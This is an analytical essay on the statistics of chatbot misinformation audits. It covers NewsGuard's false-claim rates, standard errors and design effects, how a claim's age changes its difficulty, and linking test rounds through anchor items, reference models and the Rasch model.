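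The change in the panel matters much less. When DeepSeek appeared, NewsGuard tested it with the December 2024 prompts, and it repeated false claims in 30% of responses and gave non-answers in 53%. If DeepSeek had been in the December round, the panel's false-claim rate would have been 39.4% instead of 40.3%, and its non-answer rate 24.5% instead of 21.7%.

### How much information 300 responses contain

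Whether 17 points is a large difference depends on how much a round's result varies with which ten claims the analysts chose. The usual measure of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a sample's result and the result that an unlimited supply of similar claims would give. It treats the ten claims as a random draw from the falsehoods that NewsGuard might have picked. That is only roughly true, but without some such assumption, a round's result applies only to its own ten claims.

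Let a round have $m$ claims with $k$ responses to each, so that $m = 10$ and $k = 30$ for ten chatbots. Let $Y_{cj}$ be 1 if response $j$ to claim $c$ repeats the falsehood and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the expected false-claim rate. The variance of a single response is $p(1-p)$. If all responses were independent, the standard error of the round's rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{mk}}$$

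If the responses were independent, a rate of 35% from 300 responses would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. But responses to the same claim are not independent. If a clear debunking is easy to find, most chatbots will find it, and if the falsehood dominates the search results, many will repeat it. Talbot and Olson report that in June 2025, six of the 11 chatbots repeated as fact a claim that flight data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. Several well-known news outlets had published the claim. In August, according to the technology news site The Decoder, six of ten chatbots repeated an invented story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

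Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two responses to the same claim. The number of falsehoods for one claim is a sum of $k$ responses, so its variance contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{j} Y_{cj}\Big) = k\,p(1-p) + k(k-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the claims are independent of one another, the variance for the whole round is $m$ times this. Dividing by $(mk)^2$ turns the variance of the count into the variance of the rate, and the square root gives

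$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{mk}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big]}$$

Statisticians call the expression in square brackets the *design effect*. The number of responses divided by the design effect is the *effective sample size*, which is how many independent responses would give the same precision. For a round with 300 responses and a rate of 35%:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
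|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 2.8 points |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 77 | 5.4 points |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 44 | 7.2 points |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 10.8 points |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 15.1 points |

Even a weak correlation matters because each response shares its claim with 29 others. At a correlation of 0.2, 300 responses are worth 44.

Auditors who have the results for each claim can skip $\rho$. They calculate the false-claim rate for each claim separately, take the standard deviation $s$ of those rates, and divide by the square root of the number of claims:

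$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Suppose ten claims are tested with 30 responses each, and the counts of falsehoods are 0, 3, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 15, 18 and 24. The total is 105 of 300, or 35%. The rates for individual claims range from 0% to 80% with a standard deviation of 25.5 points, so the standard error of the overall rate is 8.1 points. With only ten claims, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way, from about 17% to 53%. Treating all 300 responses as independent would give an interval of 30% to 40%. Calculating the standard error from the rates for each claim also works when some chatbots are much better than others, since every claim goes to the same panel.

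### Is a rise of 17 points unusual?

NewsGuard's public summaries give only totals, but comparing the rounds gives a rough estimate of how much they vary. The false-claim rates of the 11 complete rounds have a standard deviation of 7.0 points. If all responses were independent and nothing changed, it would be about 2.6. If the choice of claims alone caused the whole spread, $\rho$ would have to be about 0.22, and the effective sample size would be about 41.

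Some of the spread must have other causes, because the chatbots and the news changed as well, so the true sampling error may be below 7 points. But to find out whether the two Augusts stand out from the ordinary ups and downs, the full spread is the better yardstick. The standard error of a difference between two such rounds is

$$\sqrt{7.0^2 + 7.0^2} \approx 9.9 \text{ points}$$

The 17-point rise is 1.7 times that. In a series with this much variation and no trend, two rounds would differ by at least 17 points about one time in ten. The actual rate is similar, as five of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 rounds are at least 17 points apart. The rise is therefore unremarkable when one counts claims, but if one counted the 600 responses as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 500,000 comparisons.

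Averaging each year's rounds uses more of the data than comparing two single rounds. The false-claim rate averaged 26.3% over the six complete rounds of 2024 and 28.5% over the five of 2025. The standard error of that 2-point difference is about 4 points, so the series is compatible with a moderate rise or fall, but a doubling over the period is very unlikely.

### How many claims a round needs

The same formulas tell auditors how large an audit to plan. A common aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real change of $\delta$ points, while accepting a false alarm in one of 20 comparisons where nothing has changed. For this, $\delta$ must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false alarms, and 0.84, for the 80%.) If each round uses $m$ new claims, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2/m}$, and solving for $m$ gives

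$$m = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Judging from NewsGuard's series, $s$ is roughly $7.0 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 22$ points. The table shows the number of claims needed in each round for this value and, because the estimate is uncertain, for a lower and a higher one.

| Standard deviation between claims | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points | To detect 17 points |
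|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 142 | 36 | 13 |
| 22 points | 304 | 76 | 27 |
| 30 points | 566 | 142 | 49 |

With the middle value, a round needs about 76 claims to detect a 10-point change and about 300 to detect a 5-point change. A round of ten claims can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or larger.

Using new questions each round makes it as hard to conclude that nothing has changed as to conclude that something has. In April 2025 the fail rate was the same as in March, 137 of 330 responses. NewsGuard concluded that the month's major updates, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had brought no improvement in handling news. But the April audit used ten new claims, so it could easily have missed a real improvement of 10 percentage points.

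Adding claims reduces the standard error more than adding prompts per claim. At a false-claim rate of 27% and a correlation of 0.2 between responses to the same claim, NewsGuard's design has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Using nine prompts per claim instead of three would reduce it only to 6.4 points, while using 30 claims with three prompts each would reduce it to 3.9 with the same total number of prompts.

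Auditors can gain precision without collecting more responses. If they tested 30 claims with one prompt each, and rotated the three styles among the claims, they would still collect 300 responses but lower the standard error to about 4.3 points. However, they could no longer compare the three styles on the same claim. They would also have to research 30 falsehoods instead of ten, which may well be the most demanding part for a small team.

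Another option is to pool rounds. Twelve monthly rounds contain 120 claims, enough to detect a change of about 8 points from one year to the next. Four quarterly rounds contain 40, enough to detect a change of about 14 points. NewsGuard's move to quarterly audits therefore makes a yearly trend harder to detect, unless it also increases the number of claims. Pooling also represents the year better than one very large round would, because claims from the same month share the same news. If August is full of breaking stories, 300 claims from August will measure that month very precisely but the year poorly.

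These numbers all apply to audits that use new claims in each round, with no link between the rounds. If auditors instead test two versions of a chatbot on the same claims in the same week, most of the variation between claims cancels out, and they can detect the same change with far fewer claims.

### Perplexity's rise from 0% to 47%

NewsGuard first published results for individual chatbots in the August 2025 round, saying that a year of data was now robust enough to draw conclusions about each company. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, changed the most. According to The Decoder, it refuted every false claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims 46.67% of the time (14 of 30) a year later. Euronews (2025) noted that NewsGuard's report did not explain the decline.

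The standard formula doesn't work for the first of these results because it gives a standard error of zero when there are no falsehoods, as if the auditors had proved that Perplexity never repeated a false claim. It is better to ask how high the true rate could have been while still leaving a fair chance of finding no falsehoods. If every claim had a 26% chance of drawing at least one falsehood, all ten would still draw none 5% of the time. So the ten claims of August 2024 rule out a very high rate, but not one of 10% or 15%.

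The strength of the second result depends on how many claims the 14 falsehoods came from, which the results for each claim would show. Each claim has three prompts, so at least five of the ten claims must have drawn a falsehood, against none of ten the year before. If it was exactly five, and all 20 claims were shuffled and dealt into two groups of ten, those five would all land in the same group about 3% of the time. That would be fair evidence for a chatbot chosen in advance, but Perplexity stands out because its change was the largest of the ten chatbots. The chance that at least one of ten chatbots would show such a pattern by luck could be as high as one in three. If seven claims drew a falsehood, that chance falls to about 3%, and the evidence is much stronger.

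Every chatbot got the same claims, so we can compare Perplexity with the others. The average rate rose by 17 points and Perplexity's by 47, which means harder claims in general can't explain all of Perplexity's rise, though these particular claims may have been unusually hard for it. NewsGuard's general explanation doesn't fit Perplexity well either, because it had answered and refuted every claim in August 2024 and so had no refusals to give up. Something may have changed in how Perplexity searched or chose its sources, but we can't tell what from these two rounds.

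Smaller changes for single chatbots carry almost no information. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that Gemini's rate had risen from 7% to 17%. That is a rise from two responses to five out of 30, and one difficult claim could account for all three extra falsehoods. For a chatbot with a rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 between its answers to the same claim, the standard error of a 30-prompt round is about 11 points. Comparing two such rounds can reliably detect only a change of about 42 points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would require 176 claims per round, and detecting a 5-point change would require about 700.

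NewsGuard tested the original ten chatbots month after month, so it has the data to average each one's results over many rounds, as in the comparison of 2024 with 2025 above. Those averages would support firmer statements about individual companies than the results from the two Augusts do.

Comparisons between chatbots within one round are more reliable, provided the gap is wide. In August 2025 Claude repeated falsehoods in 3 of 30 responses and Inflection's Pi in 17, so Pi must have done worse than Claude on at least five of the ten claims. ChatGPT and Copilot, at 40% and 37%, differed by only one response. When the audits began in July 2024, the best chatbot repeated 7% of the falsehoods and the worst 70%, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* (2024).

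### Fewer refusals

The clearest change in the series is that chatbots became much more willing to answer.

| Average share of responses | Six rounds of 2024 | Five rounds of 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehoods | 26.3% | 28.5% | +2.2 |
| Non-responses | 23.6% | 8.1% | −15.5 |
| Refutations | 50.1% | 63.4% | +13.3 |

Every 2025 round had a lower non-response rate than every 2024 round. If the order of the 11 rounds were random, the chance of the five 2025 rounds having the five lowest rates would be 1 in 462. The change in the panel can't explain the drop, because DeepSeek declined to answer more often than the others did. Analysts may have become stricter about what counted as a non-response, but that alone seems unlikely to have cut the rate from 31% to zero. Several companies also added web search during this period, which is consistent with the drop.

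Between the two Augusts, falsehoods replaced slightly more than half of the lost non-responses, but the averages over all 11 rounds suggest that refutations replaced most of them. The increase in refutations is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence of a real change, though weaker than the evidence for the fall in non-responses. Part of the increase could also come from models becoming more sceptical of claims in general, which an audit without true claims can't detect.

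NewsGuard is therefore probably right that web search replaced refusals. It also concludes that this made chatbots much more likely to spread falsehoods, but that conclusion rests mostly on the August 2025 results. In July 2025, chatbots had declined only 5% of prompts and repeated 20% of the falsehoods, one of the lowest rates in the series. Web search may still do harm when a story is so new that only the false version is online. To test that, auditors would need to give the same chatbot the same claims on the same day with search on and off.

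A second solid finding is that the problem has persisted. The false-claim rate was at least 18% in every regular round with a published figure, and it was still above 28% in January 2026. The test is deliberately difficult, and a third of its prompts come from someone trying to produce misinformation. The US broadcaster VOA reported that these malign prompts produced about 70% of the repeated falsehoods in the September 2024 round. That round had 54 falsehoods, so about 38 came from the 100 malign prompts and 16 from the 200 others. The rate for people who were not trying to deceive anyone was therefore about 8%, less than half the published 18%.

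NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a later test that left out the malign prompts. In July 2026, the American public broadcaster worked with NewsGuard to ask six popular chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots correctly debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Google, whose Gemini was among the six, objected that such questions are rare in ordinary use and that many answers marked as failures contained useful context.

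This is not evidence of improvement on the 65% of August 2025, because the two tests differed. NPR and NewsGuard dropped the malign prompts, tested fewer chatbots and used only state propaganda. NPR scored the answers by its own rules, which counted a partly correct answer as a failure. Some of the narratives had been circulating since December 2025, which gave fact-checkers up to seven months to debunk them.

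## When the news changes how hard a question is

A chatbot's answer to the same test item depends partly on what people have written about the claim, which can change within days. To compare two rounds of testing, auditors therefore need to know how old each claim was when they tested it.

### One claim from its first day to its ninth month

The table shows how often two systems repeat the invented claim about the secretly withdrawn measles vaccine. One is a chatbot that searches the web, and the other is a snapshot without search whose training data ends before the claim appeared. The percentages are also invented.

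| Age of the claim | What a search finds | Chatbot with search | Snapshot without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | A few posts making the claim | 30% | 20% |
| Day 4 | Hundreds of copies, no fact-check | 50% | 20% |
| Week 3 | Copies and several fact-checks | 15% | 20% |
| Month 6 | Mostly fact-checks | 5% | 20% |

The snapshot's training data doesn't cover the claim, so its answers rely on general information about vaccines and health ministries, and its rate stays the same. The chatbot with search gets worse for a few days and then much better, although nobody has changed the model. If auditors tested such claims on day 4 in one round and in week 3 in the next, the chatbot's rate would fall from 50% to 15%. A rule that auditors must test every claim in the month it spreads is too loose to prevent this.

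The early rise comes from copies of the falsehood. NewsGuard says the pro-Kremlin Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper suggesting that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

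Fact-checks, by contrast, can make questions much easier. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on their built-in knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to each truth label. When the researchers supplied summaries from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Fact-checks probably can't help much more than this, because the summaries more or less contain the answers, and an ordinary chatbot would first have to find the relevant fact-check.

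Suppose that after six months the developer releases a new version whose training data includes the fact-checks. The new version may refute the claim even without search. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checks to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. The item has then become easier only for the new version, which will look more truthful on it even if it is no better at handling a rumour it has never seen.

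In the ninth month, the ministry really does withdraw the vaccine, because a newer one has replaced it. The correct answer to "Has the ministry withdrawn the vaccine?" has changed, so a model that keeps giving the old answer is now wrong. The German broadcaster DW found a real case of this in 2025, when an AI assistant said Olaf Scholz was chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Answer keys can go out of date too, so auditors need to date them to avoid marking up-to-date answers wrong.

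### Full Fact's questions before and after publication

The best direct evidence that claims get easier comes from another project by the same charity. From February 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots a neutral question about a claim before publishing its fact-check, then repeated the question afterwards. It counted 39 major errors in five months. The chatbots gave wrong answers about at least 20 claims before publication, compared with six afterwards. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

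Three of the claims show the pattern for individual chatbots. They concerned an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant, and a 2025 video of a march in Britain that people shared as footage of a 2026 march. Full Fact recorded 11 wrong answers to these three questions across chatbots and versions before publication, and four afterwards. ChatGPT got all three wrong before publication and none wrong afterwards.

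Some of the improvement could be luck, since a chatbot that is wrong half the time will often be right on the second try. But luck would also turn right answers into wrong ones about as often, and Full Fact describes five of the six later entries as mistakes a chatbot "continued" to make, so very few were new. The new fact-checks are the most likely reason for the improvement, although the companies may also have updated their chatbots in the meantime.

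Google later retested the claims and said its systems consistently debunked them. This doesn't contradict Full Fact's results, because by then the fact-checks were online for Google's systems to find.

### NewsGuard's reply on replication

NewsGuard makes this argument more generally. It says that anyone who repeats one of its audits weeks or months later will probably get different results, and that this isn't evidence of a flaw in the audit. Results can change because new debunkings appear, companies update their systems, and users differ in subscription, location, language and chat history. Full Fact's before-and-after comparison supports the first reason. But a second audit can also differ in its items, prompts and scoring, which NewsGuard's explanation doesn't cover.

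The best test case is *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Pravda network in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In March 2025 NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In the study, only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported the falsehood. The researchers put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, all on 22 April 2025.

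The 13 prompts were of three kinds:

- five adapted from NewsGuard's report, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social
- three about broad claims that major media had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine
- five about obscure details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

The first five prompts may have been easier because NewsGuard's widely cited report had come out the month before. That can't explain a low rate on the last five, which Alyukov and colleagues chose because the details were too obscure for anyone to have debunked publicly. Each group of five prompts produced 160 answers, so even if all 21 falsehoods had come from one of these groups, its rate would have been only 13%.

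Prompt style probably explains much more of the gap. All 13 prompts were neutral yes-or-no questions, while NewsGuard's audits also use leading and malign prompts. The rate in the Pravda report would fall from 33% to about 15% if leaving out the malign prompts lowered it by the same proportion as in the September 2024 round. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

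The choice of chatbots matters too. Gemini supported the falsehood in 13.5% of its answers, compared with about 2% for the other three chatbots combined, and accounted for 14 of the 21 cases. When Gemini answered the same prompt repeatedly on the same day, 17% of the pairs of answers disagreed, so a replication that tries each prompt once could get different results by chance alone.

The 5% estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 13 prompts. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points if answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. That is far too small to explain a gap of 28 points, so the two audits almost certainly measured different things. The 5% is a reasonable estimate for people who ask direct questions about such claims, but it is weak evidence of how chatbots respond when someone asks them to write propaganda.

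Alyukov and colleagues also found that chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, all of them to the NewsGuard prompts or the obscure ones and none to the broad claims. They attribute this to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A test item gets easier when someone debunks its claim, so an item about an obscure claim that fact-checkers never address may stay just as hard for years.

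NewsGuard's reply is therefore right about one source of disagreement, but it can't show that a particular score was correct. To check a score, outsiders would need the original prompts, the saved answers with their dates, and the scoring rules. Alyukov and colleagues complain that the Pravda report lacked a full prompt set and coding scheme. NewsGuard says it gives researchers fresher claims and prompts on request. Researchers can use these to test whether chatbots are still vulnerable, but not whether the published 33% was accurate.

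The reply gives another reason to doubt the trends in NewsGuard's own series, because fact-checkers may respond faster in some months than in others.

### A claim's age and the date of the test

Three things can move the false-claim rate over time. The chatbots may change, each month's new claims may be harder or easier than the last, and every claim ages. The difficulty is that any two of the relevant dates fix the third number:

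$$\text{age} = \text{test date} - \text{date the claim appeared}$$

Demographers have the same problem when they try to separate the effects of people's age, their year of birth and the current year. For an audit, number the quarters so that January is 0, April is 1 and July is 2. Let $R(q,t)$ be the false-claim rate, in per cent, for claims that appeared in quarter $q$ and that auditors test in quarter $t$. If all the trends are straight lines and the first rate is 20%, then

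$$R(q,t) = 20 + a(t-q) + b\,t + c\,q$$

Here $a$ is the effect of a claim ageing by one quarter, $b$ is the change in the chatbot per quarter, and $c$ is the difference in difficulty between one quarter's claims and the next. If auditors always test claims when they are new, then $q = t$ and the formula becomes $20 + (b+c)\,t$, so the audit measures only the sum of $b$ and $c$. A rise of 6 points per quarter could mean that the chatbot is getting worse by 6 points, that the claims are getting harder by 6 points, or that the two changes together add up to 6.

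The grid shows the two extreme cases. In both, a claim gets 4 points easier with each quarter it ages. Where a cell has two numbers, the first applies if the chatbot is getting worse and the second if the claims are getting harder.

| | Tested in January | Tested in April | Tested in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January claims | 20% | 22% or 16% | 24% or 12% |
| April claims | – | 26% | 28% or 22% |
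| July claims | – | – | 32% |

An audit that tests only new claims produces only the diagonal figures, 20%, 26% and 32%, which are the same in both cases. The rise to 35% that NewsGuard reported for August 2025 is a change along such a diagonal.

Full Fact tested the same claims at two dates, so its comparison follows a row. NPR and NewsGuard's test follows a column, because they asked all 30 questions in July 2026, about narratives that dated back as far as the previous December. This holds the chatbots fixed, but if they did better on the December narratives than on the July ones, the reason could be either the narratives' age or an easier set of claims. NPR published only one average for all ages, so readers can't tell whether there was a difference.

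Filling in the rows helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose auditors retest the January claims and get 16% in April and 12% in July. Each quarter's new claims may be harder than the last while the chatbot stays the same, as in the grid. But the grid would be identical if the chatbot were getting worse by 6 points per quarter, new claims were equally hard each time, and each claim became easier by 10 points per quarter instead of 4. To decide between the two explanations, auditors need outside information, such as results from a model they know hasn't changed.

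### Fourteen days of news questions

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing how much the diagonal moves when auditors keep the age of the items nearly constant. From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers generated 150 multiple-choice questions a day from same-day BBC News articles in six languages. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search on, usually within 24 hours of publication. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct, and daily accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.3 percentage points.

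The daily average varied hardly more than it would by chance. Each day had 900 answers, and if they were all independent, the standard deviation of the daily average would be about 1.1 points. A weak correlation between answers to the same question, around 0.1, would account for the remaining variation. So over two weeks, neither the daily news nor any silent updates noticeably moved the average.

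If the study had asked 10 questions a day instead of 150, the same variation between questions would have given a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with 7 points between NewsGuard's rounds. The number of questions may therefore explain much of the difference in stability between the two audits.

Two weeks is too short to show how the news changes an audit over a year, and the questions were about true details in well-indexed articles, not about falsehoods. The study also found that the design of the questions can matter much more. On one day in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. In another test, Suzgun and colleagues slipped a false detail into questions about real events. Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on these. An auditor who added more such questions in the second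 round would see a far larger change than the news caused in those two weeks.

### Designs that separate the chatbot from the news

The simplest improvement is to retest claims at set ages, for example two days, 30 days and 180 days after they first appear. Auditors can then compare results on two-day-old claims with last year's, and measure how fast claims become easier. For each claim, they should record when it appeared, when the first fact-check came out and when the true answer last changed.

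Auditors should keep the retest items secret until the last retest. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries that Bing's search summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for those queries. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. A good score on a claim that the company has seen may mean only that somebody fixed that one answer.

A reference model supplies the outside information that the grid lacks. In the example above, auditors could run January's snapshot on July's new claims in July. If the claims have gotten harder and the chatbot hasn't changed, the snapshot will score 32%, the same as the current version. If the chatbot has worsened by 6 points per quarter, the snapshot will score 20%.

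This works only if the snapshot is unchanged, and with live search it may not be. Suzgun and colleagues warn that companies can update search indexes, rankings and safety filters without changing the model's name. Turning search off avoids this, but July's claims may involve people and events missing from the January snapshot's training data, which could make them harder for the snapshot but not for the new version. Turning search off also changes what the audit measures. On the US and Canadian questions in the 14-day study, the chatbots scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it, where random guessing would give 20%.

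Auditors can partly keep later information out of the comparison by freezing search results. On the day of the test, they save the pages that a search returns for each item, and later they give the same pages to both the old and the new version, so neither can read fact-checks published afterwards. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that documents written after a claim measurably inflate the score of a model that reads them. Freezing the pages doesn't help if a model's training data already includes the outcome, so the safest items for this comparison are claims that appeared after the training data of both versions ended.

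A test with frozen pages also doesn't measure how well the product searches, only how well the model reads its sources, so auditors need a live test as well. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 errors and attributed 71.5% of them to finding no useful source or finding the wrong one. One question, in Hindi, asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. The BBC article said 7%, but models found English sources that said 10–12% and answered from those.

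Auditors can also measure the state of the news directly. For each of its questions, NPR checked the first page of results in ordinary search engines and noted whether every relevant link repeated the false story. Auditors could do this in every round. If the share of items with no correct result on the first page rose from 10% to 40%, they would have good reason to think the news had made the test harder. On such items, even an excellent chatbot may only be able to say that it found no confirmation. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* suggests that if misinformation usually spreads before good counter-evidence exists, there is a limit to how well any system can perform using only the evidence available at the time.

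Auditors can sort questions into strata by topic and by how fast the story moves, and keep the number of questions in each stratum fixed from round to round. In the 14-day study, the chatbots scored 79.3% on Hindi questions and 88.9–91.3% on questions in the other five languages. Topic accounted for part of that gap, because the BBC's Hindi service published more local, transport and education stories, and chatbots scored lower on those in every language. The gap shrank when the researchers compared questions on the same topic, but it didn't disappear.

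Repeated questions work best on topics that change slowly. In 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* reported a retest of five models on questions such as how and where to vote in the United States. Experts had rated 51% of the answers inaccurate in January, and the figure in mid-March was 52%. Llama 2's answers described the same nonexistent "Vote by Text" service both times. Voting rules change little in two months, so changes in the news are unlikely to have masked a real improvement. A retest on breaking stories over the same period would have been much harder to interpret.

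## Linking rounds through shared questions or shared models

Auditors need a scale that separates a system's ability from an item's difficulty, whether they link two rounds through anchor items or a reference model. Percentages don't separate the two. *GIM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tasks that draw on several cognitive domains, points out that 70% on an easy set of questions doesn't mean the same ability as 70% on a hard one.

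### The Rasch model

The simplest such scale is the model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Let $\theta$ be a system's ability, $b$ an item's difficulty and $p$ the probability that the system answers the item truthfully. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

The left side is the *log-odds* of a truthful answer, measured in *logits*. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers truthfully half the time. This rises to 73% if its ability is one logit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two logits above.

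Predictions depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of them. When auditors analyse two rounds separately, each set of results has its own zero point, and the auditors can't compare the sets without a link to line them up.

The scale also accounts for a harder test lowering some systems' scores by more percentage points than others'. An item that is one logit harder reduces a system's chance of success from 50% to 27%, but from 95% only to 87%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the log-odds scale, gaps between systems were about as large on the new test as on the old one (the slope was 0.98, where 1 means a uniform shift). In raw percentages, the slope was 1.31.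 With only six systems, the 95% confidence interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16.

Items also differ in how well they separate truthful systems from less truthful ones. The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* $a$ for each item:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta - b)$$

With a discrimination of $a = 2$, a system one logit above the item's difficulty answers truthfully 88% of the time and a system one logit below it 12%. With $a = 0.5$, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item gives little evidence about which system is better. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys, so discrimination is a useful check on an audit's items too.

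Estimating each item's discrimination requires testing many systems. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* used 102, but few truthfulness audits test more than a dozen. For audits that small, the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, is usually the most complex model the data can support.

### Anchor items and reference models

If the anchors are as hard as before, the auditors can use them to measure how much the chatbot's ability has changed, subject to chance error. They can then work out how hard the new items are for a chatbot of that ability.

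With reference models, every item can be new, because the scores of the unchanged snapshots show how much harder the test has become. Let $L$ be the log-odds of a truthful answer, with a subscript for the system and the round. Then

$$\text{change in ability} = (L_{\text{new},2} - L_{\text{ref},2}) - (L_{\text{old},1} - L_{\text{ref},1})$$

If the reference model is the old version, the second bracket is zero, and the auditors compare the two versions directly on this round's items.

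*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) shows how much drift a set of reference models can correct. On the platform it studied, people compare answers from two models and can vote that both are bad. The share of such votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 models that had not changed, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Tracking each model separately would have suggested that 17 of them had become worse. The researchers then estimated each month's shift from pairs of other unchanged models and subtracted it. This reduced the average trend by about 86%, to 0.19 points a month, and only four models still had a significant trend, three upward and one downward.

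Using several reference models is safer than using one. If three snapshots lose 6, 12 and 18 points on the new items, the average loss is 12 points with a standard error of about 3.5. An auditor with only one snapshot would see one of those figures and could not tell that the others differ. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use nine reference models to set the difficulty of their items, including items that test whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. They then hold those difficulties fixed and estimate only the ability of each new model. This works if the new model's ability lies within the range of the nine. A much better model would answer nearly everything correctly, so they generate harder items for it and use the same nine models to place those items on the scale.

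Shared models can also connect tests that different organisations run. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) joins two public MMLU leaderboards through 22 models that appear on both. The paper warns that the leaderboards didn't test the models in exactly the same way, which may break the assumption that a model has the same ability on both.

### A test of 60 items

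Suppose an audit has 60 items with one prompt each, and scorers count an answer as truthful if it refutes the item's false claim. In the second round, the auditors keep 20 items as anchors and replace the other 40.

| | Old version, first test | New version, second test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 anchor items | 15 truthful (75%) | 16 truthful (80%) |
| 40 other items | 33 truthful (82.5%) | 26 truthful (65%) |
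| All 60 items | 48 truthful (80%) | 42 truthful (70%) |

The headline score fell by 10 points, but on the anchors the new version did 5 points better. To link the rounds, the auditors convert the percentages to log-odds, treating all the items in a group as equally hard. On the anchors, the change in ability is

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.39 - 1.10 = 0.29 \text{ logits}$$

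If the 40 new items were as hard as the 40 they replaced, the log-odds on them should also have risen by 0.29. Instead they fell from 1.55 to 0.62, or by 0.93. The new items must therefore be harder by

$$0.29 + 0.93 = 1.22 \text{ logits}$$

The auditors can now estimate how each version would have done on the other test. The old version's log-odds on the new items would be $1.55 - 1.22 = 0.33$, which corresponds to 58% correct. Adding the 15 anchors it answered correctly gives about 38 of 60, or 64%, compared with the new version's 70%. On the first test, the new version would have scored about 84%, compared with the old version's 80%. The best estimate is therefore that the chatbot improved slightly and the test became much harder.

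That estimate rests on a difference of one anchor, 16 truthful answers instead of 15. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the 5-point rise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{20}} = 0.13$$

or about 13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 31. The anchors are therefore compatible with a chatbot that became much worse, one that became much better, and one that didn't change. Nor is it certain that the new items are harder, because the 1.22 logits have a standard error of about 0.93.

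The raw scores don't prove a decline either. Even if the two tests were equally hard, the 10-point fall would have a standard error of about 8 points. The auditors can report that truthful answers fell from 80% to 70%, but they haven't shown that the chatbot got worse or that it improved.

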